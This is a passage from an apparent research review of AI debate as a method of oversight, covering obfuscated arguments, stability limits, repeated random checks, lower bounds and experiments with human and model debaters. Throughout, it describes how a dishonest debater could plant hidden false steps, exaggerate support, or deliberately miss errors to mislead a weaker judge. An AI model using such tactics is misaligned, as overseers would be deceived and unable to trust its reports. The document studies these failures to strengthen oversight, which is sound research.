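Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, even if he can't find out which papers are bad. His draw doesn't depend on what he believes about the subclaims, so, unlike in prover-estimator debate, Alice gains nothing by planting a false step that only she can recognise. She must commit to her answers before he draws and must not be able to predict the draw.

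The game also avoids the heavy computation needed to construct Bob's estimates. Under the bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, the size of Bob's strategy for 99 subclaims would include a factor of 2^(3 × 99), or about 2.5 × 10^89.

### The cost of repeating the debate

A false subclaim at one level becomes the claim under debate at the next, where Bob again has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing something false. If ρ is at the limit on all d levels, the chance that he reaches a false subclaim at the bottom is at least:

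(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d)

With ρ = 4 and three levels, he catches a false claim at least once in 64 debates on average. The full tree has 99^3 = 970,299 leaves.

One debate therefore isn't enough, since a dishonest Alice could win 63 times out of 64. Li and colleagues have the debaters repeat the game and reject Alice's answer if she loses even once. About ρ^d × log n debates reduce the chance of missing a false claim to one in n, and a larger constant multiple of that number reduces it to one in a fixed power of n. Catching a false claim with 99% probability at ρ = 4 and d = 3 takes 293 debates, less than 1/3,000 of the number of leaves.

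The saving increases with the size of the tree. Since 4 is roughly 99^0.3, ρ^d is roughly the number of leaves to the power 0.3, at any depth. In the usual theoretical setting, the depth grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so ρ^d and the number of leaves both grow polynomially with that length, but ρ^d grows much more slowly.

An honest Alice has to answer 99 subclaims correctly at each level, or 297 per debate, while the judge rules on only one. She doesn't have to expand the branches that Bob doesn't pick.

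These numbers also apply to training. A developer who rewarded Alice after each debate would reward her almost as much for lying as for telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues face the same problem in prover-estimator debate, where developers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal. If Bob chose subclaims uniformly, with no stability condition, they would need about q^d debates, where q is the number of subclaims per step.

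Debate can require a lot of computation even when ρ is low at each level. The ten-level obfuscated argument made of nested implications has two steps beneath each claim, and both have to be true. Its ρ is only 2, well under a limit of 4. But the argument has 2^10, or 1,024, leaves, and Bob needs about 4,700 debates to catch the flaw with 99% probability. Checking every leaf would be quicker. Anyone who sets a limit on ρ therefore also has to choose the depth and the number of debates.

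However, fragile steps don't always greatly increase the computation needed to decide an argument. The proof multiplies together one factor for each level, and the factors can differ. Suppose one level has ten subclaims that must all be true, and two others are majority votes with ρ = 4. The product is 10 × 4 × 4 = 160, which is manageable. A limit on the product would allow this argument, whereas a limit of 4 at every level would exclude it. This matters because UK AISI expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable step, such as spelling out what the question means before gathering evidence. If that step has two parts that must both be right, it only doubles the computation.

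Repetition makes the protocol very sensitive to honest mistakes. A single loss can count against Alice because, in the theorem, an honest Alice never loses. But if she or the judge makes a random mistake on 1% of the claims at the bottom, her chance of getting through 293 debates without a loss is 0.99^293, or about 5%, even when her original claim is true. Developers could tolerate a few losses, but at three levels a lie might add only about 1.5 percentage points to her loss rate, so they would need many more debates to distinguish lies from mistakes. With one level, a lie adds about 25 points, which is easy to detect.

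### Guarantees for both debaters

Li and colleagues' guarantees hold for each claim separately, so Alice can't concentrate her lies on a few important questions. An honest Alice wins every debate if she can answer every subclaim and has a decomposition below the limit.

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, because it works against every opponent. Bob could sometimes win faster with another strategy. If he happened to know where the flaw was, he could go straight to it and win the first debate, whereas drawing at random might take hundreds of debates. In prover-estimator debate, the proof constructs Bob's strategy for one particular Alice rather than for every opponent. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable and tractable when honesty is dominant, but they don't test this.

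The guarantee for Alice depends on her having a decomposition below the limit. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, the claim is true but fragile. Bob's objection always defeats her if she reports this honestly, so in the game as Li and colleagues define it, she has nothing to lose by exaggerating. If she claims 66 papers, she passes the check and then has a 50/66, or 76%, chance of surviving one draw. Repeating the draw 17 times reduces her incentive to exaggerate by cutting that chance to less than 1%, but only a better payoff for the honest report would remove the incentive.

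### The lower bound

A cleverer protocol could not reduce the number of checks by much if human judgment is a black box. To prove this, Li and colleagues combine Bob and the judge into a single checker, who sees the whole tree of subclaims and can talk to Alice freely. The checker may look up the human answers to m leaves, choosing each leaf after seeing the earlier answers. Working with an honest Bob can only make the judge's task easier, so a lower bound for this checker also applies to debates.

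Consider 66 supporting papers out of 99 and a checker who reads only one of them. However the checker chooses, there is some group of 17 supporting papers that they read with probability at most 17/66. If the papers in that group are the bad ones, the majority is false, but the checker will probably see nothing wrong. The general proof uses the packing program to find a neglected block like this at every level. With m lookups, the checker's chance of accepting the claim can differ by at most m/ρ^d between a tree where it is true and one where it is false. A checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs:

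m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error rate of 1%, this comes to 63 lookups. The protocol needs 293 debates for the same reliability, so it is within a factor of five of the best possible. Li and colleagues point out that the ρ^d scale also follows from the theory of composed functions that Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan developed in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013).

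The bound holds only if every leaf contains a different question. If all the leaves contain the same one, a single lookup settles the whole tree. When the questions differ, the bound is instance-wise, meaning that it applies to each particular tree and not just to the hardest trees of a given size. Li and colleagues describe it as the computation needed to decide a claim whose best decomposition has sensitivity ρ at every step, but the formal theorem fixes one tree, and the same claim can have another tree that takes much less computation to check. For RSA-2048, no checker could verify a list of factor-free intervals without examining an enormous number of them, but the short proof based on Fermat's little theorem settles whether the number is prime.

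The bound also counts Bob's lookups together with the judge's, so it limits total work, not human time. If Bob can predict how people would rule, he can go through the 293 draws himself and bring a person only the false leaf he finds. According to Li and colleagues, the doubly-efficient protocol of 2023 would go further and reduce the human rulings to one, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree of q^d leaves.

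The results here all depend on treating human judgment as a black box that answers questions and reveals nothing else. Some famous results in complexity theory do better by looking inside the computation, rewriting it as equations between polynomials and checking those equations at a few random points. Those points usually don't correspond to any question that a person could answer. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could apply these methods to human judgment, because that would essentially require reading the code that implements it. But they also say that improving on ρ^d requires relaxing the black-box assumption in some way.

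Chen and colleagues show that a verifier can need only one lookup if the source of answers has more structure, specifically if it is a low-degree polynomial. This holds even when the conclusion depends on every answer. They can put a database into this form, and they present the result as a first step towards sources that a simple machine learning model could learn. Their security proof for this case covers only cheating provers with limited computing power. It is hard to see how a person's judgment about whether a paper is sound could be expressed as a low-degree polynomial.

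### A lost debate and an undecided claim

Alice can lose a debate even if her original claim is true. The claim may have only fragile support, or she may be wrong about a paper that doesn't change the majority.

She can even lose because of how she divided the claim. Suppose she lists 99 papers but leaves out 40 that contradict her. Most of the listed papers could then support the claim even though most papers in the field do not, so correct answers about the listed papers wouldn't settle it. The combining rule therefore has to reject the list, and she loses. In Li and colleagues' protocol, ⊥ means this rejection, not an undecided verdict.

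Li and colleagues never say that a claim is left undecided when its decomposition is too fragile, so reading their result as being about abstention is an interpretation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* comes closest to this interpretation, stating in a footnote that the protocol "will simply return no answer" where stability fails. The footnote is about prover-estimator debate, but the same reasoning applies here, because a fragile argument gives the judge little evidence about whether the claim is true.

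To apply the two-debate rule here, the judge would run one series of debates for x and another for not-x. A side would establish its claim only by winning every debate in its series.

Suppose x is the claim that most of the 99 papers support the assumption, and 52 of them do. The limit on ρ is 10, there is one level, and each side has to survive 44 draws, enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability. Alice's honest case fails because three bad papers would reverse it, which makes ρ 52/3, or about 17.3, and puts it over the limit. Bob has to claim that at least 55 papers don't support the assumption, since any smaller majority would also be too fragile. Only 47 don't, so eight of his answers are lies, and he survives all 44 draws about once in a thousand attempts. Neither side establishes its claim, and the verdict is ⊥. If Alice had defended x in a single series and the judge had treated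 her loss as a "no", the judge would have been wrong.

If the overseer raises the limit to 18, Alice's honest case passes the check and survives every draw, so the verdict is almost certainly "yes". But the judge now needs 81 draws instead of 44 to keep the same error rate, so reaching a decision takes more computation.

Li and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off themselves, as one between allowing sensitive arguments and the computation needed to verify them. The next table shows its effect on three-level debates in which every step is a majority vote over 99 subclaims. The number of debates is what one side needs for a 99% chance of catching a false claim, if ρ is at the limit on every level:

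| Limit on ρ | Smallest majority that passes | Number of debates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 of 99 | 35 |
| 4 | 66 of 99 | 293 |
| 10 | 55 of 99 | 4,603 |
| 50 | 50 of 99 | about 576,000 |

At a limit of 2, the judge can decide only claims with almost unanimous support. Raising the limit to 10 leaves only narrow majorities undecided but takes over a hundred times as much computation. The judge needs a limit of 50 to decide every majority, and random draws are wasteful at that point. If Alice claims 50 true subclaims at every step, her case depends on 50^3 = 125,000 leaves, and checking each one once would take less work than running 576,000 debates.

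The limit and the number of debates have to rise together. If the overseer in the earlier example raised the limit to 18 but kept the original 44 draws, a false claim could survive about 8% of the time, and some of the extra decisions would be wrong.

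## Which true claims stay undecided, and ways to decide more of them

Raising the limit on fragility lets a judge decide more claims, but only those for which the debaters have an argument they can work through. Some true claims have no such argument, or none that anyone could write down. Complexity theory gives a rough idea of how many true claims debate leaves undecided for this reason, and researchers have proposed several methods for deciding some of them.

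### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources it takes to solve them or to check a solution. They count an amount as manageable if it is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. These classes matter for debate:

| Class | Which problems it contains | What debate needs to reach it |
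|---|---|---|
| MA | A true "yes" has a proof of polynomial length, and a fast checker who may use random choices accepts it with probability above 2/3. The checker accepts any proof of a false "yes" with probability below 1/3. | Debaters with limited computing power |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. | Debaters with unlimited computing power |
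| NEXP | A true "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time. | Unlimited debaters and cross-examination |

Theorists believe that each class is larger than the one above it in the table, but nobody has proved this.

Debate reaches NEXP when debaters can cross-examine earlier copies of their opponents. A proof with 2^100 lines is too long to write out, but Alice can answer questions about any one line. Her copies can't tailor their answers to Bob's objection, so they have to answer as if they were all reading from the same finished document.

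Barnes and Christiano hoped that trained debaters could approach these results without unlimited computing power, because a model might have learned a compact representation of a problem and could unpack only the part the judge needed to see. They now consider this too optimistic. They argue that if the honest debater has limited resources, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater is able to verify with those resources, which corresponds to MA.

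They present this as an analogy, not a theorem, but the later protocols are consistent with it. Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' game both apply to problems with proofs of polynomial length. Stable arguments reduce the work of checking those proofs, but they don't extend debate to the rest of PSPACE.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Debate can still save the judge nearly all the work of checking a proof the debaters can write out. In the simplest protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. If the step is right, Alice wins. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T.

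*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The instructions call for human judgements, such as whether a study has clear methodological flaws. Alice predicts what an expert would say about each study, and Bob challenges one of her predictions. The judge then needs an expert's opinion on that study alone.

Because experts may disagree, the full protocol lets Alice give a probability that a person would answer yes. The debaters then jointly draw a random answer, which is yes with that probability. If Bob challenges the probability, the judge collects several human answers to estimate it.

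This protocol can settle the RSA-2048 question even with the long proof. Under random checks, a judge who could read only 1,000 of the proof's 100,000 steps had to leave the question undecided. In this protocol, the honest debater writes out all 100,000 steps, and the opponent has to name a false one. Every step is true, so the judge checks the one the opponent names, finds it correct and accepts the proof. The dishonest debater can't write out a complete case for the other side, because it would have to cover more than 10^296 intervals.

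The protocol avoids obfuscation because a person could judge every step of a complete case. Bob can go through the steps, predict the human answer to each and find the flaw. But this only works if Alice can write out her reasoning in such steps. An AI system may reach an answer by a much shorter route that no person could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable version need only be polynomially longer, but the polynomial could be as large as n^100. Ten steps of the system's own reasoning could then become 10^100 steps for people.

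### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge can read and still decide correctly. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must look up in the question and the debate.

Suppose the debate is about the output of a circuit with a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads 23 bits, 20 for the gate's number and three for its output and two inputs. For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge would still read only 33 bits.

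A judge can decide a problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with some extra information that depends only on the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge would read around 20 bits for a question of a million bits. They also prove that if the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Choosing the bits at random lowers this minimum by at most about three.

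These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and what happens without it is an open problem. The main obstacle is the debaters' ability to find flaws, rather than the judge's reading time. In an obfuscated argument of 1,024 steps, Bob needs only ten bits to tell the judge which step he is challenging, but he can't pick out the right step if he doesn't know where the flaw is.

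### Claims that are hard to argue for

A long proof in which every step must hold may be too large to write out. Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and so on for twelve levels. The bottom level has a trillion steps. Alice may be able to answer correctly about any step the judge picks, but she can't write them all down, and a single false step would defeat the conclusion. Stability doesn't help, because ρ is 10 at every level and the bound ρ^d is also a trillion.

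Knowledge gained from experience is harder still to defend in a debate. Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. They think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson.

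A radiologist who has seen 50,000 scans might be sure that a shadow is harmless. She may be right because it resembles many earlier shadows that turned out to be harmless. A full justification would have to include those scans and what happened to the patients. A shorter argument about the shadow's shape and density might not support as much confidence as she has.

Barnes and Christiano describe two ways a model could fail to defend such knowledge. Every argument a layperson could follow may be so foreign to the model's concepts that the model wouldn't detect an error in it. Or the model may detect an error but be unable to convince the judge of it.

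Unsupervised translation is an extreme case. A model can learn to translate between two languages from large collections of text in each, without seeing any translated sentences. Suppose it translates a word as "debt" rather than "guilt". Its reasons may lie in how thousands of other words are used in both collections, and a judge who reads only one of the languages can't check them. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* thought a false translation might soon contradict itself. If so, a debate could rule out many wrong translations but still fail to establish the right one.

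### Barnes's two hopes

Barnes hoped that obfuscated arguments would turn out to be rare, partly because she doubted her own recipe for constructing them. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she thought the recipe might fail for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

A reply in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests why the damaging cases might be uncommon. Mild cases arise whenever someone asks for the best of something. Alice might propose a 412 km delivery route while suspecting that a shorter one exists. With more computing time, Bob may find a 405 km route and win. But ten times as much computing power would still not factor RSA-2048. Perhaps such a wide gap between knowing that an answer exists and finding it occurs only in problems with some special structure that a protocol could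 use.

The evidence from people is less encouraging. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments.

She also hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters would be able to find a flaw. Even this would not settle every true claim, because a model may have knowledge that no human-understandable argument can support.

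### Independent evidence and majority votes

One way to decide more claims is to find stable arguments for them. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each human judgement in it. The construction follows John von Neumann's method of building reliable machines from unreliable parts by using several copies of each part and taking a majority vote.

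Suppose an argument depends on whether a drug lowers blood pressure. There are five trials, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving the wrong answer. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

P(majority wrong) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

Five trials therefore reduce the chance of error from 10% to less than 0.9%, and fifteen reduce it to about one in 30,000. This matters most in a long argument. If 100 steps must all be right and each rests on a single piece of evidence with a 10% chance of error, the chance that every step is right is less than 0.003%. With five independent pieces of evidence for each step, that chance rises to 42%, and with fifteen it rises to 99.7%.

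Brown-Cohen and colleagues require s other questions as evidence for every question in the argument that goes to human judgement. Each of these s questions must give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), even given the answers to the others, where n is the length of the original question. Evidence that is right only two thirds of the time would also be enough if s grows by a factor proportional to log(n/ε).

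They warn that human judgements about the evidence can't verify this condition, because verifying it requires knowing how the evidence came about. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 post, works out what happens if the trials' errors aren't independent. Its author says nobody who works on debate has checked it. Suppose all five trials used the same model of blood pressure monitor, which has a 10% chance of being faulty. If it is faulty, every trial is wrong, and otherwise every trial is right. Each trial still has a 10% error rate, so testing the trials one at a time shows nothing unusual. But the majority is now wrong 10% of the time, and would be wrong just as often with 5,000 trials.

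This calculation is right, but the post is wrong to call a shared fault of this kind the worst case. Suppose exactly three of the five trials are wrong one time in six, with every set of three equally likely, and none are wrong otherwise. Each trial is then wrong with probability 1/6 × 3/5, which is again 10%, but the majority is wrong 16.7% of the time, so five trials are less reliable than one. This is the worst possible case for five trials, because they produce half a wrong result on average and a wrong majority requires at least three, so the majority can be wrong at most one time in six. As the number of trials grows, this maximum approaches 20%.

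The post also claims that if the errors of any two trials have a correlation of 0.01, no number of trials is worth more than 100 independent ones. This is true of how much the share of wrong trials varies, but not of how often the majority is wrong. A hundred independent trials with a 10% error rate would almost never produce a wrong majority. With a correlation of 0.01, there could be a 0.56% chance of a shared problem that makes slightly more than half of all trials wrong, so even an unlimited number of trials could have a wrong majority 0.56% of the time.

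Five trials that all support a claim have ρ = 5/3, which is the worst error rate for five trials, 16.7%, divided by 10%. Brown-Cohen and Irving announced their result in 2025, under the original definition of stability. The corrected definition allows for any correlation, so independence between pieces of evidence does not lower ρ. Adding five pieces of evidence to each step of a 100-step proof would not bring the proof under a limit on ρ.

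Evidence that bears directly on the conclusion does help. If five trials all support a claim, ρ is 5/3, whereas a proof of the same claim with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100. A judge with a limit of 4 on ρ could decide the claim from the trials but not from the proof. But the judge still needs a reason to believe that most of the trials are right, which depends on whether they share a fault.

The post suggests a partial defence, which is to estimate the correlation from past debates with the same prover and not rely on the vote if the worst-case error is too high. Under the two-debate rule, the claim would then stay undecided unless the other side established its own case. The post acknowledges that a patient dishonest prover could build a clean record first. It also considers having the debaters argue about whether the evidence is independent, but that argument would need evidence of its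 own.

### Problems with planted solutions

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a way for Bob to test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument depends on. The post models this with two oracles, black boxes that answer a question in one step. H gives human judgements, and D gives the answers that the debaters can work out with their own heuristics. Each can return 1, 0 or ⊥ ("I don't know"). D has an answer whenever H does, and sometimes when H doesn't. People could in principle check any answer from D by going through a longer series of steps.

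The aim is to avoid writing out all of those steps. Suppose Alice's argument takes 1,000 steps with the help of D, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and she explains only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps. But if D returns ⊥ at every step, Alice can make up the answers and get only one wrong. Bob can't tell which step to pick, so checking the argument takes the full million steps again.

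To prevent this, the proposal lets Bob make up a problem around a solution he already has. He gives the problem to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims to know the answer, Bob may continue the debate on that problem, where he can expose a false claim because he knows the solution. If the copy says "I don't know", he has to pick a step from Alice's argument as before.

This works against the list of intervals for RSA-2048, as long as the copy claims to know the answers. Bob multiplies two large random primes and asks the copy whether the product has a factor in a particular interval. He knows the primes, so he can arrange for the answer to be yes half the time. A copy that can't factor the number has to guess, and it would answer ten questions correctly with probability 1/1,024.

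The test requires that Bob can plant solutions to problems the debaters couldn't otherwise solve, and that Alice can't distinguish the planted problems from those that come up in debates. Problems that look almost the same can differ in whether they meet these requirements.

The post illustrates this with cryptographic hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. Suppose a problem gives a string x and asks for a string w that, combined with x, hashes to a fixed output such as all zeros. Bob can't plant a solution, because he would have to find w himself. But if the required output is part of the question, he can pick x and w at random, compute their hash and make that the required output. Nobody who hasn't seen w can feasibly tell that he did this. The same approach works for some well-known puzzles in which Bob can choose a solution first and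 then write constraints to fit it.

A more general recipe would be for Bob to pick a problem and a possible solution at random, and to reverse the problem if the solution fails. This is fair only if Alice should be able to solve the reversed problem too. For example, it is easy to find a route between two points that is no longer than a given length, but extremely hard in general to find a longer one that never visits the same point twice. The recipe would therefore require an honest Alice to solve problems far harder than those in her own argument.

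A reader asked why the copy couldn't just say "I don't know" when it notices that it can't solve the planted problem. Bob would then have to go back to guessing at a step, while Alice would still claim to know the answers in her own argument. The reply was that Bob would need a way to show that the two problems are similarly difficult, so that repeated admissions of ignorance count as evidence against Alice's claims. The researchers did not know how to define this similarity usefully or how to make the protocol work.

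If the judge did count such admissions against Alice, allowing ⊥ as a verdict would make it less serious to plant problems that are too hard. An honest Alice would have to admit that she can't solve them, and the judge would leave a true claim undecided unless the other side made a case. But if the problems are too easy, a dishonest Alice can solve them and get her obfuscated argument accepted, which raises the probability ε of accepting a false claim. A developer who isn't sure how well the problems match should therefore err towards making them too hard.

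### Debating whether a flaw would have been found

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The rules already allowed something similar, since debaters could argue in every round over which answer that round's claims supported, so that they could object to a misleading argument made up of true statements.

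For an unrefuted argument, the important number is the probability q that the debaters would have found a flaw if there was one. If the judge starts at even odds and nobody finds a flaw, the probability that the argument is correct is:

P(correct | no flaw found) = 1/(2 − q)

Suppose an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and let q be the chance that the debaters find a flaw if there is one. If they find none, the probability that the argument is sound is still about 50% when q is 0.1%, which is the chance of finding a single flawed step by checking one of 1,024 steps at random. The probability is 91% when q is 90%, and 99% when q is 99%. The judge accepts a flawed argument when the debaters miss its flaw, so keeping the rate of these errors, ε, at 1% requires a q of at least 99%. An honest debater who could show that q is this high could win with a long proof that depends on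 every step being right.

According to the reply to the reader, such a debate was the obvious next step, but the honest debater might not always be able to explain why an argument was suspicious. An expert may only be able to say that they have solved many physics problems, and that one approach feels messy and another clean. This too is knowledge from experience, which debate handles badly. For such cases, Barnes and Christiano were looking at ways to make a model's generalisations from data trustworthy without verifying each conclusion through debate.

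A judge could also try to measure q. Suppose someone inserts one error into each of 300 correct proofs, and the debaters find every error. Debaters who could find only 99% of such errors would find all 300 less than 5% of the time. But the debater attacking a true claim would have a reason to miss some errors on purpose, since a low q would get the honest proof refused. The judge would therefore have to test copies of the debaters that know nothing about the debate. The inserted errors would also have to be as hard to find as those a dishonest debater would choose. Bob has the same difficulty matching his planted problems to real ones.

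## What debates with people and trained models have shown

Researchers first noticed obfuscated arguments in physics debates between people. They have since run debates about short stories, mathematics, code and logic puzzles, increasingly with trained models in place of human debaters. Most of the judges had to pick a side. None of the reported results show how well allowing an undecided outcome protects against a debater who has learned to obfuscate, so the evidence about abstention is mostly indirect.

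### Physics debates between people

In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a good grasp of the concepts but little mathematics. One was about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside.

The first judges were online workers, who tended to rush. Later judges were better and could interact with the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could often ignore questions or pretend not to understand them.

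Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim, and the last round settled the whole debate. The judge had to pick a winner and assume that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful. An argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

For the 2020 debates, Barnes and Christiano screened the judges. Judges had to answer all five questions correctly on a short critical reasoning test and get at least one question wrong on an easy physics quiz. The physics requirement kept out people who might have solved the problems without a debate.

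Barnes and Christiano drew trees of dishonest arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches they couldn't tell which half of a tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without checking every node.

The honest trees of around 30 nodes were also hard to judge, because the debaters barely disagreed at the bottom. In the largest disagreement, one debater was practically certain of a claim and the other thought it was 96% likely. A judge who thought it was 97% likely would be closer to the second debater, so the honest side often needed a judge who was at least 99% confident. In a tree about three icebergs, the debate had reached the bottom of only one branch after more than 20 nodes, and the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of the other nodes.

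These trees show that people can deliberately write something that looks like an obfuscated argument, but not how often judges fall for it. Barnes and Christiano also found examples in free-form debates, but it was less clear how much the tactic helped there, because a dishonest debater could already rely on vagueness and distraction. Barnes added that people may not be naturally good at the strategy even if a trained model could learn it.

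### Debates about short stories

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues. They recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Each debater defended one of two answers and could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted.

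Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between human experts. In a comparison called consultancy, a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and judges were right in 74% of 96 cases. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference.

These judges could in effect decline to decide by leaving their reported probability at 50%. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people, so judges in consultancies would on average have scored higher by abstaining at the start.

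The study also gives a rough idea of what abstention would have achieved. Judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. If an overseer had treated every less confident judgement as undecided, the error rate among decided debates would have fallen only from 16% to 12%. A calibrated judge with the same threshold would be wrong at most 5% of the time, so the judges were overconfident in the range where an overseer would want to rely on them.

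The scoring gave debaters a strong reason to aim for a stalemate. Each debater scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. A debater whose answer stood at 10% could raise their score from −3.3 to −1 by bringing the judge back to 50%. A debater who could hold the judge at 50% would need a 73% chance of success to justify trying for 90% at the risk of ending at 10%. In terms of the earlier payoffs, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a draw would be worth about 0.47.

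Obfuscation doesn't seem to have been a significant problem in the debates Michael and colleagues studied. They looked for the causes of each wrong judgement and found that the debate was hard to follow in 4% of them, or about one debate. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46%, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. These figures cover only wrong judgements, so they leave out any debate in which a confusing argument made the judge less confident in the right answer.

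Michael and colleagues also blame obfuscation for 52% of the errors in consultancy, but they use the word differently, to mean that the consultant kept the judge from seeing a relevant passage. This was much harder to do against an opponent who had read the story.

The two tasks differ mainly in whether debaters can look up a mistake. If a debater misrepresents a story, the opponent can look for a passage that contradicts them and quote it. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, which a person can read in full. In the physics debates, the debaters could know that an answer was wrong but had no text to check it against. A dishonest argument about a story also rarely needs hundreds of steps, and the story debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

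Irving thinks the later experiments were too weak to detect the problem. Michael and colleagues concede part of this. They note that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up on it too early, and that some questions might lead to arguments too complex for the judge and end in a stalemate. They hoped that a judge who could express uncertainty would at least not be confidently wrong in such cases.

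In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made judgements more accurate by training models to debate, where earlier attempts had failed to show a significant gain. But their debaters also argued for one of two given answers to QuALITY questions, so this result doesn't show that debate can handle an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

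### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou used QuALITY to test prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, debated whether a given answer was correct. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge, checking the final claim several times and taking a majority vote. The debate ended with a decision to accept or reject Alice's answer.

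Guan and Hou trained the two models for up to 100 iterations. They updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, to imitate the order of play in the theory. They report that the models consistently failed to learn truthful or robust reasoning and instead settled into degenerate strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

The model was probably too small for the task. Before any training, Guan and Hou ran debates on 300 questions and found that the quality of Bob's estimates varied widely. Some apparently perfect scores came from debates in which Bob hadn't given a valid probability. A model that can't reliably follow the rules is unlikely to build or detect a subtle obfuscated argument.

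Guan and Hou also changed the rewards. In the original protocol, Bob loses whatever Alice gains, but they trained Bob to minimise the Brier score, the squared difference between his estimate and the true answer (1 for true, 0 for false). This simplification removes much of the pressure on Bob to be consistent.

Suppose Bob gives a probability of zero to a claim supported by the earlier argument, which has one wrong step among 1,000. If he gives every step 99.9%, his average Brier score is 0.000999. If he gives every step 100%, it is 0.001, so overconfidence worsens his score by only a millionth. But giving every step 100% implies that the claim is certainly true, which contradicts his estimate of zero. In the two-round game described earlier, Alice would gain 10 points from this contradiction in the first round.

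Alice's reward changed too. It encouraged her to find subclaims that Bob had misjudged, but also to reach final answers that the judge models considered correct. In the original protocol, nobody tells her which final answers are correct.

Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain their experiment's failure, and that the theoretical equilibrium may be hard to reach by updating a model gradually. They may be right, since the theorem gives no method for finding Bob's strategy. But one experiment with small models and altered rewards can't distinguish this explanation from the other two. The experiment also provides no evidence about an undecided outcome, because every verdict was either accept or reject.

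### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Capable models can help a weaker judge even without training for debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with patterns on grids. One model proposed a solution and defended it, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then labelled the solution correct or incorrect.

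They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. They measured performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
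| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

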